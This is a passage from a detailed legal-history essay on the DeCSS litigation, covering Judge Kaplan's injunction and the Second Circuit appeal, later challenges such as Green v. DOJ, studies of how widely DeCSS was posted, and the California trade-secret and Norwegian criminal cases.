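- know that it is circumvention technology that nobody may lawfully offer; and
- create or maintain the link for the purpose of spreading that technology.

The defendants met all three conditions. They had asked other sites to post DeCSS, checked that those sites had it, and advertised the links as a way to get it. Under this test, a reporter who links to a site to show readers what a dispute is about might avoid liability, although the reporter's purpose would be open to argument.

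The appeals court upheld the order but did not adopt Kaplan's test. Newman saw no need to decide whether the First Amendment requires a rule that strict, and the government had questioned the standard of proof. He decided only that the studios did not have to prove intent to cause harm, and that links need not get the same treatment as printed addresses.

The defence had compared Corley's list to a newspaper that prints the addresses of bookshops selling obscene books. Newman thought the two differed because the authorities can act against a bookshop before it sells many copies, while a linked file is available worldwide before anyone can act. He concluded that courts had to accept either some loss of communication or some unlawful decryption, and he left that choice to Congress. Owners of linked sites that also contained lawful material could make it available for linking again by deleting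 DeCSS.

### Whether the injunction was futile

The defendants told Kaplan that an injunction would be like locking the barn door after the horse had gone, because DeCSS was already all over the internet. Kaplan admitted that this possibility had troubled him, but he gave several reasons for issuing the order.

Kaplan reasoned that if wide distribution were a defence, anyone expecting an injunction would have an incentive to get as many other people as possible to break the law first. Corley's appeal for mirrors came close to this, although hundreds of sites had already posted the program by then. Kaplan also would not accept that any internet user could destroy valuable intellectual property rights simply by posting something online.

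Kaplan then compared the defendants to someone who threatens to burn a pasture. A court would stop that person even if a wildfire were approaching and part of the pasture had already burned. Likewise, every day that 2600.com posted or linked to DeCSS, someone who did not have it might get it there. He also hoped the decision would encourage respect for intellectual property by warning others that courts could act against them too.

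The incentive argument, that courts should not reward people for making mirrors, is a good reason not to excuse a defendant, but it does not show that an order will remove any mirrors. Kaplan's order bound Corley and his company. Stopping the other sites would have required more lawsuits, and Kaplan acknowledged that many foreign sites might be beyond the court's reach. He thought the ban on links was useful mainly because it could make those foreign copies harder for Corley's readers to find.

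The pasture analogy assumes that each new fire destroys something that would otherwise have survived. That is less clearly true of a program. If readers would have found DeCSS elsewhere in a few minutes, removing it from 2600.com prevented almost nothing. But 2600.com was popular and offered a long list of links that its staff had checked. The injunction probably made DeCSS somewhat less convenient to get for people who did not know where else to look, though the opinions contain no estimate of how many there were.

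Kaplan's account of how programs spread also weakens his answer. Earlier in the judgment, he compared DeCSS to a disease that passes from person to person, rather than an outbreak from a poisoned well, which officials can end by closing the well. Everyone who receives the program can pass on a perfect copy, so he wrote that finding the original source "accomplishes nothing". This is a good argument for acting before a program spreads, but by August 2000 DeCSS had been spreading for nearly a year. The main practical justification for the order was therefore its effect on other people, which Kaplan could only predict. More people had posted DeCSS after the January injunction, although Corley's campaign was partly responsible.

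### Function as a proxy for harm

Lee Tien, one of Bernstein's lawyers, was also on Corley's appeal brief. He had argued in a law review article that when judges talk about what code does, they are using function as "a proxy for effects or harm". Unlike a punch, which has an immediate effect, a program does nothing until a person decides to run it. Tien thought that a court that restricts code because of its function avoids asking how likely that person is to cause harm and how much responsibility belongs to the publisher.

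Kaplan accepted Tien's description of function but rejected his conclusion. He thought the link between publication and misuse was close enough, because some people will use any tool that gets past security measures, and both the program and the films can be copied without limit. Copyright owners could once trace illegal books to a printing press and shut it down, but they often could not trace the misuse of DeCSS.

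This is a reasonable answer for DeCSS, which had one purpose and took no skill to use. Even so, publishing the program did not directly cause the harm. Newman conceded that the first person to unscramble a disc costs the studio nothing, since that person has to buy the disc. The studio loses money only if the person then shares the film. Kaplan's answer also depends on evidence about a particular program and how people use it, so it does not justify a general rule that functional code gets less protection. Newman quoted Kaplan's passage on causation at length, then concluded more broadly that the functionality of computer code "properly affects the scope" of its protection.

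The defence and its supporters also compared code to blueprints and recipes, which the First Amendment protects even though people use them to make things. One brief called code "as passive as a cake recipe". Newman replied that a recipe or blueprint produces nothing unless a person understands it, makes decisions and acts, whereas a user can run a program without understanding it. This difference is real, and it applies to source code as well as object code, because people can also compile a program that they cannot read. Newman's own comparison of code to the combination of a safe fits this distinction less well, since a combination is only information until someone reads it and turns the dial.

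Newman observed in a footnote that some programs could already translate English descriptions into source code, and predicted that as technology improved, more instructions written for people would also run on computers. Such translation was rudimentary in 2001 and is now routine. He used the point to show that code is speech, but it also undermined the distinction, because if a computer can turn a written description into a working program, the description begins to meet his test for function too.

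Another of Tien's examples, the lathe template, fits neither side neatly. The template is a pattern for shaping metal or wood, and a machinist may want it for the information it contains, according to *Functional Speech* (Healy, 2020). One person can use it to guide a machine, and another can learn from it how a part is made. Newman could exclude the template because, like Kerr's padlock, it has no notation. But the example suggests that the difference between function and expression depends partly on how people use a thing, so a court cannot distinguish them just by examining the thing.

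### Touretzky's evidence

David Touretzky, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, testified for the defence that code and ordinary language can convey the same method. In *Source vs. Object Code* (Touretzky, 2000), an essay he submitted to the court in July, he called the division of code into two classes a "false dichotomy". He had collected versions of the CSS method on his university website, ranging from plain English to low-level code. According to EFF's account, reposted by Linux Today as *EFF Detonates Mind Bomb in Court on Final Day of DVD Trial*, he showed the court step by step how a series of 1s and 0s expressed an idea that also appeared in the English and C versions. He added that programmers use code to communicate precisely, so a ban would restrict his ability to explain himself.

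Kaplan found this convincing. He thanked Touretzky for a "lucid explication" and adopted the view that human language, source code and object code form a continuum of ways to express an idea. But he did not accept that this made the ban invalid. Touretzky had called it irrational for the January order to forbid the code but allow an English description of the same method. Under questioning, he admitted that this meant the order was either too broad or too narrow. Kaplan did not pursue the point, explaining that the order was limited to code only because the studios had asked for nothing more.

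That explanation was worrying for anyone who wanted to publish a description. Mark Lemley, a Berkeley law professor whose work Kaplan had cited, told Salon (2000) that the judge would have considered a broader order if the studios' lawyers had asked for one. Touretzky called the distinction "bizarre".

Touretzky's evidence strongly rebuts the claim that code contains no ideas, but both courts had already rejected that claim. The evidence is weaker against Newman's argument, which depends on whether a computer can run the text. It may even help the studios, because if an English version conveys the same method and remains lawful, banning the code suppresses less of what programmers want to say. But a competent programmer can recreate the program from a good enough description, so the secret can keep circulating among skilled people unless the ban also covers descriptions, which looks much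 more like censorship.

### How the rule has fared

The decision left researchers unsure what they could publish. According to the Congressional Research Service, Edward Felten, a Princeton professor who had testified for the defence in the DeCSS trial, accepted a music industry group's public challenge to break its copy protection. After he announced plans to present the results at a conference, the Recording Industry Association of America wrote that doing so would violate the DMCA, and he withdrew the talk. The association later dropped its threat, but he sued anyway to establish his right to publish, and a trial judge dismissed the case. In July 2001 the authorities arrested Dmitry Sklyarov, a Russian programmer attending a hacker convention in Las Vegas, over a program that unlocked electronic books. Prosecutors agreed that December to drop the charges in exchange for his testimony against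 his employer. Neither case produced a ruling on whether the DMCA could constitutionally be applied to research.

In 2016 Matthew Green, a Johns Hopkins University computer scientist who looks for security flaws, and Andrew Huang, an inventor, challenged section 1201 in Washington. They argued that the code they wrote was protected speech, according to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Matthew Green v. DOJ* (2022). Green wanted to examine protected devices and sell an academic book about getting past access controls. Huang wanted to sell a device, NeTVCR, that would get past the encryption on high-definition video so that customers could save and edit it. He suggested that customers might show a presidential debate and a live commentary on the same screen.

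According to the D.C. Circuit's later decision in *Matthew D. Green v. United States Department of Justice* (2024), Green had obtained an exemption for his research by 2021. The trial judge held that the trafficking ban did not cover his book, because it had uses other than circumvention and he was not marketing it for that purpose. According to the Free State Foundation (2022), a group that supports the law, the government conceded at the first appeal that his plans were lawful, so in December 2022 the appeals court found that he probably lacked standing to sue. Green could sell his book, but no court decided whether the First Amendment would have protected him if the statute had applied. The outcome also fits the distinction Touretzky found irrational, in which a book about circumvention was lawful and a tool was not.

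Huang lost on the merits in 2022, when the D.C. Circuit held that section 1201 targets circumvention and the supply of tools for it, "not the expressive content of computer code." The court applied intermediate scrutiny, as Newman had, and thought the statute passed easily. It also considered the harm Huang's device would cause, observing that the device would defeat almost every system for protecting video. This partly answers Tien's objection, because the court looked at likely consequences as well as function.

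Green and Huang then dropped the claims about their own plans and asked the court to strike down the provisions for everyone. To succeed, they had to show that the law's unconstitutional uses far outweighed its lawful ones. In August 2024 the D.C. Circuit found that they had not identified any unconstitutional use. Judge Pillard pointed out that section 1201 also covers software in cars, medical devices and alarm clocks, where getting past a lock often has nothing to do with expression. She doubted that the law burdened even a teacher who wanted to show part of a film, since the teacher could play the disc and fast-forward to the scene.

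The plaintiffs also argued that the Librarian of Congress acts as a censor when granting exemptions, by deciding who may circumvent a lock before speaking. A similar argument about export licences had briefly succeeded in *Bernstein*. Pillard rejected the plaintiffs' argument because section 1201 is more like a trespass law, which applies to protesters and burglars alike, than a law that requires permission to publish. She left open challenges by people who could show that the law unreasonably restricted their own speech, or that the Librarian had favoured particular content.

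Pillard paid less attention to code than Newman did. Newman started from the premise that DeCSS was speech and explained why Congress could restrict it anyway. Pillard described supplying circumvention tools as conduct that is "not inherently expressive" and compared it to selling lock picks for breaking into bookshops. But neither Green nor Huang was in Corley's position. Huang wanted to sell a device, and Green's remaining arguments mostly concerned people who wanted access to films and books. The 2024 ruling is therefore better evidence that section 1201 as a whole can withstand a constitutional challenge than that every ban on posting source code could.

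Courts also disagree about how far the statute extends. In 2004 the Federal Circuit held that it covers only circumvention with a reasonable connection to copyright infringement. The Ninth Circuit rejected that reading in 2010, and the D.C. Circuit expressed no opinion because the plaintiffs had not relied on the narrower reading. That reading would protect some tools without a First Amendment ruling.

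Scholars have criticized the framework on different grounds. Healy cited *Sorrell*, a 2011 Supreme Court case in which a data-mining company planned to feed information to an algorithm, as an example of speech with no human listener. If courts protected such speech, a program would not need the human reader that Newman's analysis required. Silva (2026), in *Expressive Software Development*, argues that treating code as writing in a foreign language no longer fits how people make software. Developers now assemble programs largely from other people's components, often in compiled form that they cannot read, and governments increasingly require particular designs instead of banning particular code. Silva's criticism is weaker for DeCSS, which programmers read and discussed, and which the studios wanted to ban outright.

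## What happened to DeCSS after the injunction

Kaplan's injunction forced 2600.com to remove DeCSS and the links to it, but the site's staff left the addresses as plain text, so visitors had to copy an address and paste it into a browser. Nearly four weeks after the judgment, the list still held more than 200 addresses, according to a Salon article excerpted by LinuxSecurity. The article put the total delay gained by nine months of litigation at "about two seconds". Seltzer noted in *Where can you find DeCSS?*, a web page at Harvard's Berkman Center, that the studios and their allies had listed many of the sites in their own court papers.

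Newman later accepted that courts could treat links and printed addresses differently. The injunction also forbade offering DeCSS in other ways, and the studios could still have argued that the list did so, but they would then have been asking a judge to ban printing addresses.

In July 2000, 2600.com had listed nearly 500 addresses. Some of the sites that later disappeared from the list may have taken DeCSS down after the judgment, or 2600.com may have removed dead entries. Seltzer also recorded that CNN removed a link from one of its journalists' stories. CNN may not have acted out of fear of the law, since its owner, Time Warner, was on the studios' side of the case.

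### Counting the copies

In September 2001 Touretzky tested how hard it was to find a copy by searching Google for the file name of css-auth, a Linux program that did much the same job as DeCSS. He got 830 results, of which Google judged 399 likely to be distinct. The first 20 led to 18 different sites. Nine had copies of the file and eight others linked to copies elsewhere. He then checked ten results much further down the list and found copies on six of those sites. Touretzky (2001) concluded in *Declaration of David S. Touretzky in Support of Motion for Summary Judgement* that anyone who looked could find the program in seconds. He was a witness for the defence in a related California case, but his method was simple enough that the other side could have repeated it.

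To find out whether copies were becoming rarer, Kristin Eschenfelder, who studies information policy, and the law professor Anuj Desai searched the web repeatedly between January 2001 and March 2003. They used AltaVista, then a popular search engine, to find English-language pages containing the word DeCSS, removed duplicates, and separated sites that posted the program from those that only linked to it. Both kinds of page became less common. They found 28 posting sites at the start and 23 at the end, and seven sites kept the program up throughout. Most of the sites in the final sample therefore either had not offered DeCSS continuously since the first sample or had not appeared in AltaVista's results at the start.

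A drop of five sites is small enough that the study's method could have caused it. AltaVista showed at most 200 results when the study began but later showed all results. It also seemed to change which pages it favoured, because the June 2002 results included far more commercial index pages than before. New pages could take one to five months to appear, and unpopular ones might never appear. The researchers did not check that every file labelled DeCSS was DeCSS. Their sample also left out non-English pages, although an informal search in June 2003 found six probable posting or linking pages among the top 50 such results.

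The study's late start matters even more. The first sample dates from five months after Kaplan's judgment and more than a year after the industry began sending letters, so the study could not count sites that had already complied and would have missed any large effect the lawsuit had in 2000.

### Who posted it, and where

Eschenfelder, Howard and Desai (2005), in *Who posts DeCSS and why?*, analysed the text on sites that posted DeCSS and found that most gave no reason for posting it. Many showed only a file name. The most common reason given was that anyone who buys a DVD should be able to play it on the operating system of their choice. The next most common was that the film industry was using lawsuits and threatening letters to intimidate people. Only five sites in each sample mentioned the law, and none presented DeCSS as a tool for piracy.

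The researchers concluded that much of the posting was protest, though often about free speech or corporate behaviour rather than copyright. They suggested that even a bare file name could, without explanation, make a statement to other programmers who knew the dispute. That is plausible for some sites, but an old download that its owner forgot to delete would look the same. The absence of piracy talk also proves little about how visitors used the program, since anyone who wanted to encourage piracy had good reason not to say so on a public page.

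*The limits of DeCSS posting* (Eschenfelder, Desai and colleagues, 2005) analysed 87 websites found through Google in spring 2004 and hosted in the fifteen countries then in the European Union, mainland China, Hong Kong and Macau. Most of the sites that posted DeCSS were in northern Europe, especially the Netherlands, Germany, the United Kingdom and France. The study found few in Hong Kong, Ireland, Italy and Greece, and none in mainland China, Macau, Luxembourg, Spain or Portugal. *Global copyright protest?*, a conference paper on the same subject (Eschenfelder, Desai and colleagues, 2005), reported substantial evidence of protest in the EU, some in Hong Kong and little in mainland China, where sites that discussed DeCSS treated it as a video or cracking tool.

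Kaplan's order had no force in any of these places, so it cannot explain the differences between them. Local law might explain some of them, since seven of the fifteen EU countries had passed their own bans on circumvention by January 2004. But the contrast between northern Europe and China seems to have more to do with how many people cared about free software and the American lawsuit. It might also reflect how thoroughly Google indexed each country's sites.

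### A T-shirt, a poem and a prime number

The 26-month study found that one kind of posting grew, as more sites offered DeCSS in forms that a computer could not run without further work, such as pictures of the code. Many of these forms came from Touretzky's online collection, the Gallery of CSS Descramblers, which he opened in March 2000. One early exhibit was written in an invented programming language that had no compiler, so no computer could run it. After he testified for Corley, strangers sent him more exhibits, including a song and a portrait of Jack Valenti, the MPAA's president, with the program hidden in the image data.

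In February 2001 the MPAA wrote to Touretzky that his site was unlawful and that it had asked his internet provider to remove it. He thought the form letter was probably a mistake, but he replied asking which of the several dozen versions the MPAA objected to, and on what legal ground. Gallagher (2001), in *Movie Industry Frowns on Professor's Software Gallery*, put a similar question to Mark Litvack, the MPAA's legal director for anti-piracy. Litvack said that posting a working tool for academic purposes might be no different in law from posting it for people who want to make copies. He said the MPAA would not necessarily worry about the song or a T-shirt, because a shirt is "not a device that, by itself, does anything."

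The T-shirt came from a company called Copyleft, which printed DeCSS source code on it and promised EFF four dollars per shirt sold. Customers had ordered more than 2,000, according to a company statement carried by LWN, a Linux news site. Protesters wore the shirts outside a California courthouse, and a lawyer for the DVD Copy Control Association submitted them as evidence. The association then sued Copyleft for misusing its trade secrets, as The Register's *Clothing company hit by anti-DeCSS suit* (2000) reported. The association did not share Litvack's relaxed view, because trade secret law restricts disclosure, and a shirt can disclose a method as well as a website can.

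Under the DMCA, the shirt raised the same issue as Karn's book of ciphers, whose code someone had to type in before running it. Litvack's answer makes sense if the law targets ease of use, but his reasoning would also excuse uncompiled source code posted on a web page.

The programmer Seth Schoen described the whole decryption method in a poem of 456 haiku-style stanzas. He sent it to Touretzky anonymously because the association had been willing to sue a T-shirt seller. Schoen (2004) later explained that he addressed would-be censors directly in the poem so that readers would see that censoring it meant censoring a person. He thought people more easily dismissed ordinary source code as mechanical.

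By Newman's reasoning, most of the poem is a recipe, because a programmer would have to understand it and then write the program themselves. But the poem also contained the player key that DeCSS used, and in April 2001 the *Wall Street Journal* printed those stanzas in full. Turning the rest of the poem back into a program would take hours of skilled work, but anyone could turn the key back into digits in a minute or two, so putting the key into verse hardly made it less convenient to use.

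Phil Carmody used the fact that every computer file is a number. Computers store the letter H as 72 and i as 105, so a file containing only the word "Hi" can be read as 72 × 256 + 105, or 18,537. In March 2001 Carmody compressed the source code of a DVD decryption program and padded the file until its number was prime, or divisible only by 1 and itself. The number had 1,401 digits, according to *48565...29443 (1401-digits)*, an entry in an online catalogue of primes (Caldwell, 2001). Carmody wanted a number that mathematicians would have their own reasons to publish, so he also produced a longer one, of 1,905 digits. In Vice's *Can a Number Be Illegal?*, he said the reason for keeping the archived prime was "its size, nothing more."

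The joke exposed a difficulty in the wording of the order. Out-Law, a legal news service, quoted the court's definition of DeCSS, which covered "any computer program, file or device that may be used to decrypt" DVDs. A file containing the prime arguably fits, because another programmer had written a tool to turn the number back into source code. The definition is much harder to apply to a printed table of large primes. But every forbidden file is a number, including a pirated film, and the legality of distributing one depends on what someone is offering to the public and why. Carmody chose his number because it contained the program, so his example does not show that banning a program is as absurd as banning arithmetic.

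Lawyers disagreed about how far the ban went. *Other DeCSS Issues*, a 2002 USENIX lecture slide by the law professor Pamela Samuelson, listed the gallery, with its haiku, and the T-shirts among the things that would violate the DMCA under the reasoning in Corley's case. That reading is broader than Litvack's and hard to reconcile with what Newman wrote about recipes. The studios had little to gain from a test case. One of their lawyers told the *Wall Street Journal* that there were practical limits to what the industry would spend fighting such works. In 2004, Schoen wrote that Touretzky was still waiting for an answer.

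### Deterred or out of date

By the time of the 26-month study, DeCSS was no longer a very good way to unlock a DVD. It relied on one player key, taken from a software player made by Xing. The designers of CSS had prepared for such a leak by giving different players different keys, 409 in all. The studios revoked the Xing key, so neither Xing's old player nor DeCSS could open new releases.

Revocation defeated DeCSS but did not protect the films. The researcher Frank Stevenson had shown in 1999 that the CSS cipher was badly designed, and others soon recovered the rest of the player keys. Newer programs did not need a player key, because they could exploit the cipher's weakness to unlock a film in less than a minute. By November 2001 Touretzky could name several programs that were easier to use than DeCSS, as well as free players that showed films directly. In 2003, someone who wanted to watch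 or copy a DVD had little reason to look for DeCSS, and website owners had little practical reason to keep offering it.

This probably explains much of the fall in postings, but not why more people posted the program in forms that computers could not run, since a prime number was no better than DeCSS at opening new discs. Some of them may have hoped to avoid a lawsuit, and others were making a political point. The law influenced Touretzky, who told Gallagher that he would probably not post the newer, simpler copying software because he cared more about speech than piracy and was "really interested in not getting sued". He had already defied the MPAA over the gallery, so less determined people may well have been more cautious.

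A count of sites offering the newer programs would help show whether DeCSS became rarer because people feared the law or because it was obsolete. If fear was the main cause, sites offering the newer programs should have become rarer too, whereas obsolescence would have affected only DeCSS. Eschenfelder and Desai did not make that comparison. Touretzky's declaration lists foreign sites with downloads, reviews and tutorials for the newer tools, which suggests that obsolescence was the main reason for the decline and that the law affected what Americans were willing to post. Some copies must also have disappeared when people abandoned their personal websites for other reasons. The decline in copies of DeCSS did not make films harder to unlock.

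### Companies and free software

The studios did much better against companies. 321 Studios sold DVD Copy Plus and DVD-X Copy, which let customers make backup copies of their films. It sued first, in April 2002, asking a court to declare its products lawful, according to Pinsent Masons' *Movie industry wins DVD copying software case*. But DWT's *U.S. District Court Enjoins 321 Studios* (2004) reported that on 19 February 2004 Judge Susan Illston, in California, held that both products violated the trafficking ban and barred the company from making or distributing them.

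Like Newman, Illston rejected the argument that a DVD's buyer has authority to decrypt it, and she held that 321 had no permission to use the CSS keys its software relied on. She also rejected the argument that the DMCA unconstitutionally burdens fair use, according to Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS 2004). She relied on a Supreme Court ruling that the First Amendment protects people less when they repeat other people's speech than when they make their own. The following month 321 was appealing against a second injunction, from another court. It had already laid off staff and told the judges that without a stay its "chances of survival are slim" (Stanford CIS 2004), and it closed that August.

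RealNetworks, a much larger company, tried a more cautious product in 2008. It had a CSS licence, and its RealDVD program saved films to a hard drive in encrypted form so that customers could not easily pass them on. The studios and the DVD Copy Control Association still won a preliminary injunction in August 2009 from Judge Marilyn Patel, who had ruled for Bernstein in the 1990s that source code is speech. RealNetworks settled the following year and gave up the product.

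Both companies had offices, paying customers and money to lose, so an injunction could end their products. Free DVD software was harder to suppress. Videolan began as a student project at the École Centrale in Paris, and Ogle at Chalmers University in Sweden. Both projects released their source code under a licence that lets anyone copy and republish it, so if one site removed the code, other people could still post it elsewhere. Videolan's programmers later put the decryption code into a separate library, libdvdcss, which other free players can use, and it has stayed available for more than two decades. However, several major Linux distributors leave it out of their standard systems because of the legal risk, so their users have to download it separately.

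## DeCSS as a trade secret in California, and the Nordic trials

Unlike the studios' case in New York, the DVD Copy Control Association's case in California depended on DeCSS being secret. The association licensed CSS to makers of DVD players. On 27 December 1999 it sued everyone it could identify who had posted DeCSS or linked to it, claiming that the program disclosed its trade secrets. It asked only for an order to stop the disclosure, not for damages. One defendant, Andrew Bunner, was a part-time Linux user who had learned of the program on Slashdot, a news site for programmers. He fought the order in the California courts until 2004.

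The association had to show that CSS was still secret, that someone had obtained the secret by improper means, and that Bunner knew or should have known this when he posted it. California law does not treat reverse engineering alone as improper. The association therefore relied on the ban on reverse engineering in the licence that appeared on screen when a customer installed Xing's software player.

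### The January 2000 injunction

Judge William Elfving refused an emergency order two days after the association sued, but he granted a preliminary injunction on 21 January 2000, the day after Kaplan's first order in New York. A preliminary injunction applies until trial, so the judge must predict who will win and compare the harm each side would suffer in the meantime. The Superior Court of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Injunction* (2000) barred the defendants from disclosing DeCSS, the CSS keys and algorithms, or anything derived from them.

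The judge admitted that the association had no direct evidence that Johansen had done the reverse engineering or had clicked to accept Xing's licence. He inferred this from circumstantial evidence, mostly defendants' boasts about their disrespect for the law. He considered the harm to the defendants "truly minimal", because they only had to take down the files and could go on discussing the subject. But the association could lose its secret permanently, and it could not switch to a new code because millions of people already owned discs and players.

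DeCSS had been online for more than three months when Judge Elfving ruled. He reasoned that if posting a trade secret on the internet destroyed it, anyone who took one would post it as quickly and widely as possible. He refused to ban links because he thought site owners could not be responsible for everything on the sites they linked to. Judge Kaplan later did ban links.

Meanwhile, the association's own lawyers had included source code that it claimed as a trade secret in a court filing dated 13 January and forgotten to ask the judge to seal the filing, according to *DVD Lawyers Make Secret Public* (McCullagh, 2000). Elfving sealed it on 26 January, but copies were already widely available on the web.

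### A reversal on speech grounds

Only Bunner appealed. In *CA Appellate Decision Overturning DeCSS Injunction in DVDCCA v. Bunner* (2001), Justice Premo of the California Court of Appeal assumed that the association had a good trade secret claim but still reversed the injunction. He held that the DeCSS source code was "pure speech", which made a pretrial order against publishing it a prior restraint. The association could justify such an order only with an interest more fundamental than the First Amendment itself, and Premo did not think a statutory right in a trade secret qualified.

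The association replied that courts often forbid people to publish copyrighted work. Premo thought this was a poor comparison. The Constitution authorises Congress to grant copyrights, but trade secret law has no such basis. It also has no fair use exception for critics and scholars, and a trade secret can last forever, while copyrights expire. Courts had also issued injunctions to protect trade secrets, but Premo noted that those defendants had used the secret in business or broken a promise to keep it, while Bunner had only published it.

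Premo left open whether the association could get damages or a permanent injunction after a trial. Those remedies would not help most trade secret owners much, because a trial cannot make a published secret secret again. On his reasoning, a judge probably could not stop even a thief who announced plans to publish a stolen formula, if the thief had never promised to keep it confidential.

### The republisher and the stolen goods

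In August 2003, the Supreme Court of California reversed Premo's decision in *DVD Copy Control v. Bunner*. Justice Brown agreed that code is speech but held that the injunction was content-neutral. Elfving had issued it because Bunner's files disclosed the association's property, not because of any message in them. For the same reason, and because the order responded to earlier unlawful conduct, Brown did not consider it a prior restraint.

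A content-neutral injunction may burden no more speech than necessary to serve a significant government interest, a slightly stricter test than ordinary intermediate scrutiny. Brown found that Elfving's order met this test because a trade secret has value only while it stays private, and she could think of no less restrictive way to protect one than to forbid its disclosure.

Bunner objected that he had no connection to whoever had taken the secret. He relied on *Bartnicki v. Vopper*, a 2001 case in which the US Supreme Court protected people who broadcast and published a recording of a phone call between union officials, even though they had reason to know it had been recorded illegally. Brown answered that someone who knowingly acquires stolen property has no better right to it than the thief, and that the same should apply to a stolen secret. She distinguished *Bartnicki* because the phone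 call concerned a public issue and the Supreme Court had expressly declined to extend its ruling to trade secrets. She thought that only encryption enthusiasts were likely to care about what the CSS secrets expressed, and that disclosing them added nothing to the public debate about copy protection.

The DeCSS source code was relevant to the debate about CSS because it was good evidence of how well CSS worked. David Wagner, a cryptography researcher at the University of California, told the trial court that publishing flaws in supposedly secure systems serves the public, and that the code let people analyse DVD security without tedious reverse engineering. The comparison with stolen goods is flawed because the owner of a stolen painting gets it back when a court takes it from the buyer, but removing a file from Bunner's site gives the association nothing if everyone else still has a copy.

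Brown did not have to address this second problem because she assumed Elfving's findings were correct, including his finding that CSS was still secret. She called her decision "quite limited" and sent the case back to the Court of Appeal to check the evidence independently.

Her opinion wrongly stated that Bunner's site was among those that refused to remove DeCSS after receiving takedown demands. The Supreme Court of California deleted that statement in October 2003. The industry's lawyers had listed 66 letters they sent in November 1999, none of them to Bunner, and he had phoned as soon as he received the complaint to say he would take his site down.

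### Justice Moreno's separate opinion

Justice Moreno agreed that the First Amendment does not rule out every preliminary injunction against publishing a trade secret. But he considered the association's claim "patently without merit" and would have ended the case immediately.

Moreno also disagreed with Brown about prior restraint. Her main precedents concerned protesters at abortion clinics. Judges had ordered them to keep their distance, but they could still express their message elsewhere, whereas Elfving had forbidden Bunner to publish the information anywhere. Moreno worried that a judge might silence someone after a brief hearing, only for a trial to show that the speech was protected. California judges could grant a preliminary injunction if the legal questions were difficult and the plaintiff had much more to lose. For injunctions against publishing, Moreno wanted to require the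 plaintiff to show that it was likely to win, however the harms compared.

The association had not done so. Under California law, information is readily ascertainable if it is available in trade journals or reference books, and Moreno asked why publication on numerous websites should be any different. Elfving had praised the association for acting quickly, but the statute requires actual secrecy as well as reasonable efforts to preserve it, so an owner who makes those efforts can still lose the secret.

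Moreno also doubted that anyone had acquired CSS improperly. He did not think a company could use a consumer licence to make reverse engineering improper, particularly against someone who had never accepted it. He cited a 1982 decision about two locksmiths who had lawfully worked out the key codes for a type of tubular lock and published them. The appeals court overturned an injunction against the publication, even though the codes would open the locks.

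### How much exposure destroys a secret

The case went back to Premo and the two colleagues who had joined his first opinion. In February 2003 Bunner had asked the Supreme Court to dismiss it as moot, submitting declarations that DeCSS was available at hundreds of places online and that computer science courses taught the flaws in CSS. The association opposed him, and the court refused. After both sides filed their briefs on remand, the association dropped its lawsuit and asked the Court of Appeal to dismiss the appeal. This time Bunner objected, and the judges kept the case because the same issues could arise again and escape review.

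In the California Court of Appeal's *DVD Copy Control Association Inc. v. Andrew Bunner* (2004), Premo reversed the injunction again, this time mainly because the association had not proved its trade secret claim. He explained that secrecy is relative, so a secret may survive an obscure or quickly removed posting as long as it does not become generally known to competitors or others who could profit from it.

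In July 1999 someone on Slashdot urged readers to download CSS code and get it "spread around as widely as possible", so Premo thought an eager audience was waiting when DeCSS appeared in October. Wired News reported on the program in early November. When the association sued, it told the court it had found DeCSS, or links to it, on at least 118 web pages in 11 states and 11 countries.

Premo considered whether CSS was still secret when Bunner posted DeCSS and at the time of the injunction. If CSS was already public when Bunner posted the program, he had not disclosed a secret and was not liable. The association had no evidence that CSS was still secret then, and could not say when he had posted the program. If CSS became public later but before the injunction, Bunner might be liable, but an order against disclosure would have no secret left to protect.

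The association argued that Bunner should be liable anyway if he knew where the information came from. Premo replied that almost everyone who hears about a well-publicised leak also hears that someone obtained the information improperly. On the association's theory, a member of the public could break the law just by passing the information on to a friend.

Together, Brown's and Premo's rulings mean that a court can stop a republisher who knows that someone took a secret improperly, but only while the information is still secret. That may not be long: in a 1995 case that Moreno cited, 10 to 12 days on the internet had been enough to end a trade secret. The association sued 82 days after DeCSS first appeared. Premo found no evidence in the record that CSS was still secret, but he did not finally decide that it had lost its protection, because a trial might have produced other evidence.

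### The thief who posts a secret

The Los Angeles Times' *DVD Group Seeks Reversal of Ruling on Decoding Tool* reported that the association's lawyer, Robert Sugarman, warned at the Supreme Court hearing in May 2003 that an infringer could post a secret and then argue that an injunction was pointless because the secret was already out. Some opponents of the lawsuit had done something similar. Kaplan recorded that after Elfving refused the emergency order, one person announced a contest with DVDs as prizes for distributing the most copies of DeCSS and for the most elegant and "lowest tech" methods of doing so.

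Premo shared this concern. He quoted an earlier judge's warning that a defendant who is anonymous or has no money can destroy a valuable secret and leave nobody to hold liable. But he pointed out that the original thief can still be held liable if a court refuses a preliminary injunction. In a 1966 case, a company had misused another firm's secrets to build a storage system for the US Navy and later published those secrets. The court held that the company could still owe damages, even if everyone else was now free to copy the information.

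This is a good answer when the thief is a business that can pay. Such a business is also unlikely to publish the secret, because it wants to keep it from other competitors. The answer does little for an owner whose secret reaches hobbyists who want everyone to have it. Premo accepted this limitation because a state cannot use trade secret law to take information out of the public domain. Elfving's approach would have preserved the association's legal right to the secret but would not have removed the copies on other people's sites.

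### Johansen's two acquittals

The association and the film industry also complained to Økokrim, Norway's economic crime unit, in January 2000. Prosecutors charged Johansen under section 145 of the penal code, which punishes opening other people's letters and breaking a protection to get unauthorised access to data. They asked for a 90-day suspended sentence. The number of people who already had DeCSS did not matter, because the charge was about unauthorised access.

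The Oslo first instance court acquitted Jon Johansen on 7 January 2003. It held in *Jon Johansen Court Decision* (2003) that people who have bought a film may watch it in a way the producer did not intend. It also held that disclosing the CSS keys was not in itself unauthorised access to data. Johansen was not an accomplice to anyone who used DeCSS unlawfully, the court found, because the program also had a lawful use. The US trafficking ban, by contrast, covers a program designed primarily for circumvention even if it has a lawful use.

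Seven appeal judges unanimously upheld the acquittal on 22 December, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Oslo Court OKs Personal Copying of DVDs*. The prosecution had argued that DeCSS left an unscrambled copy of the film on the user's hard disk, which CSS was supposed to prevent. The judges answered in *The Norwegian DVD case* (Borgarting Appellate Court, 2003) that Norwegian copyright law allowed copying for private use, and that buyers could reasonably want a spare because discs scratch easily. They also held that sellers could not remove that right with small print on the cover. IPKat (2004) reported that Økokrim let the deadline for a further appeal pass. The European Audiovisual Observatory cautioned after the first acquittal that newer legislation might have led to a different result.

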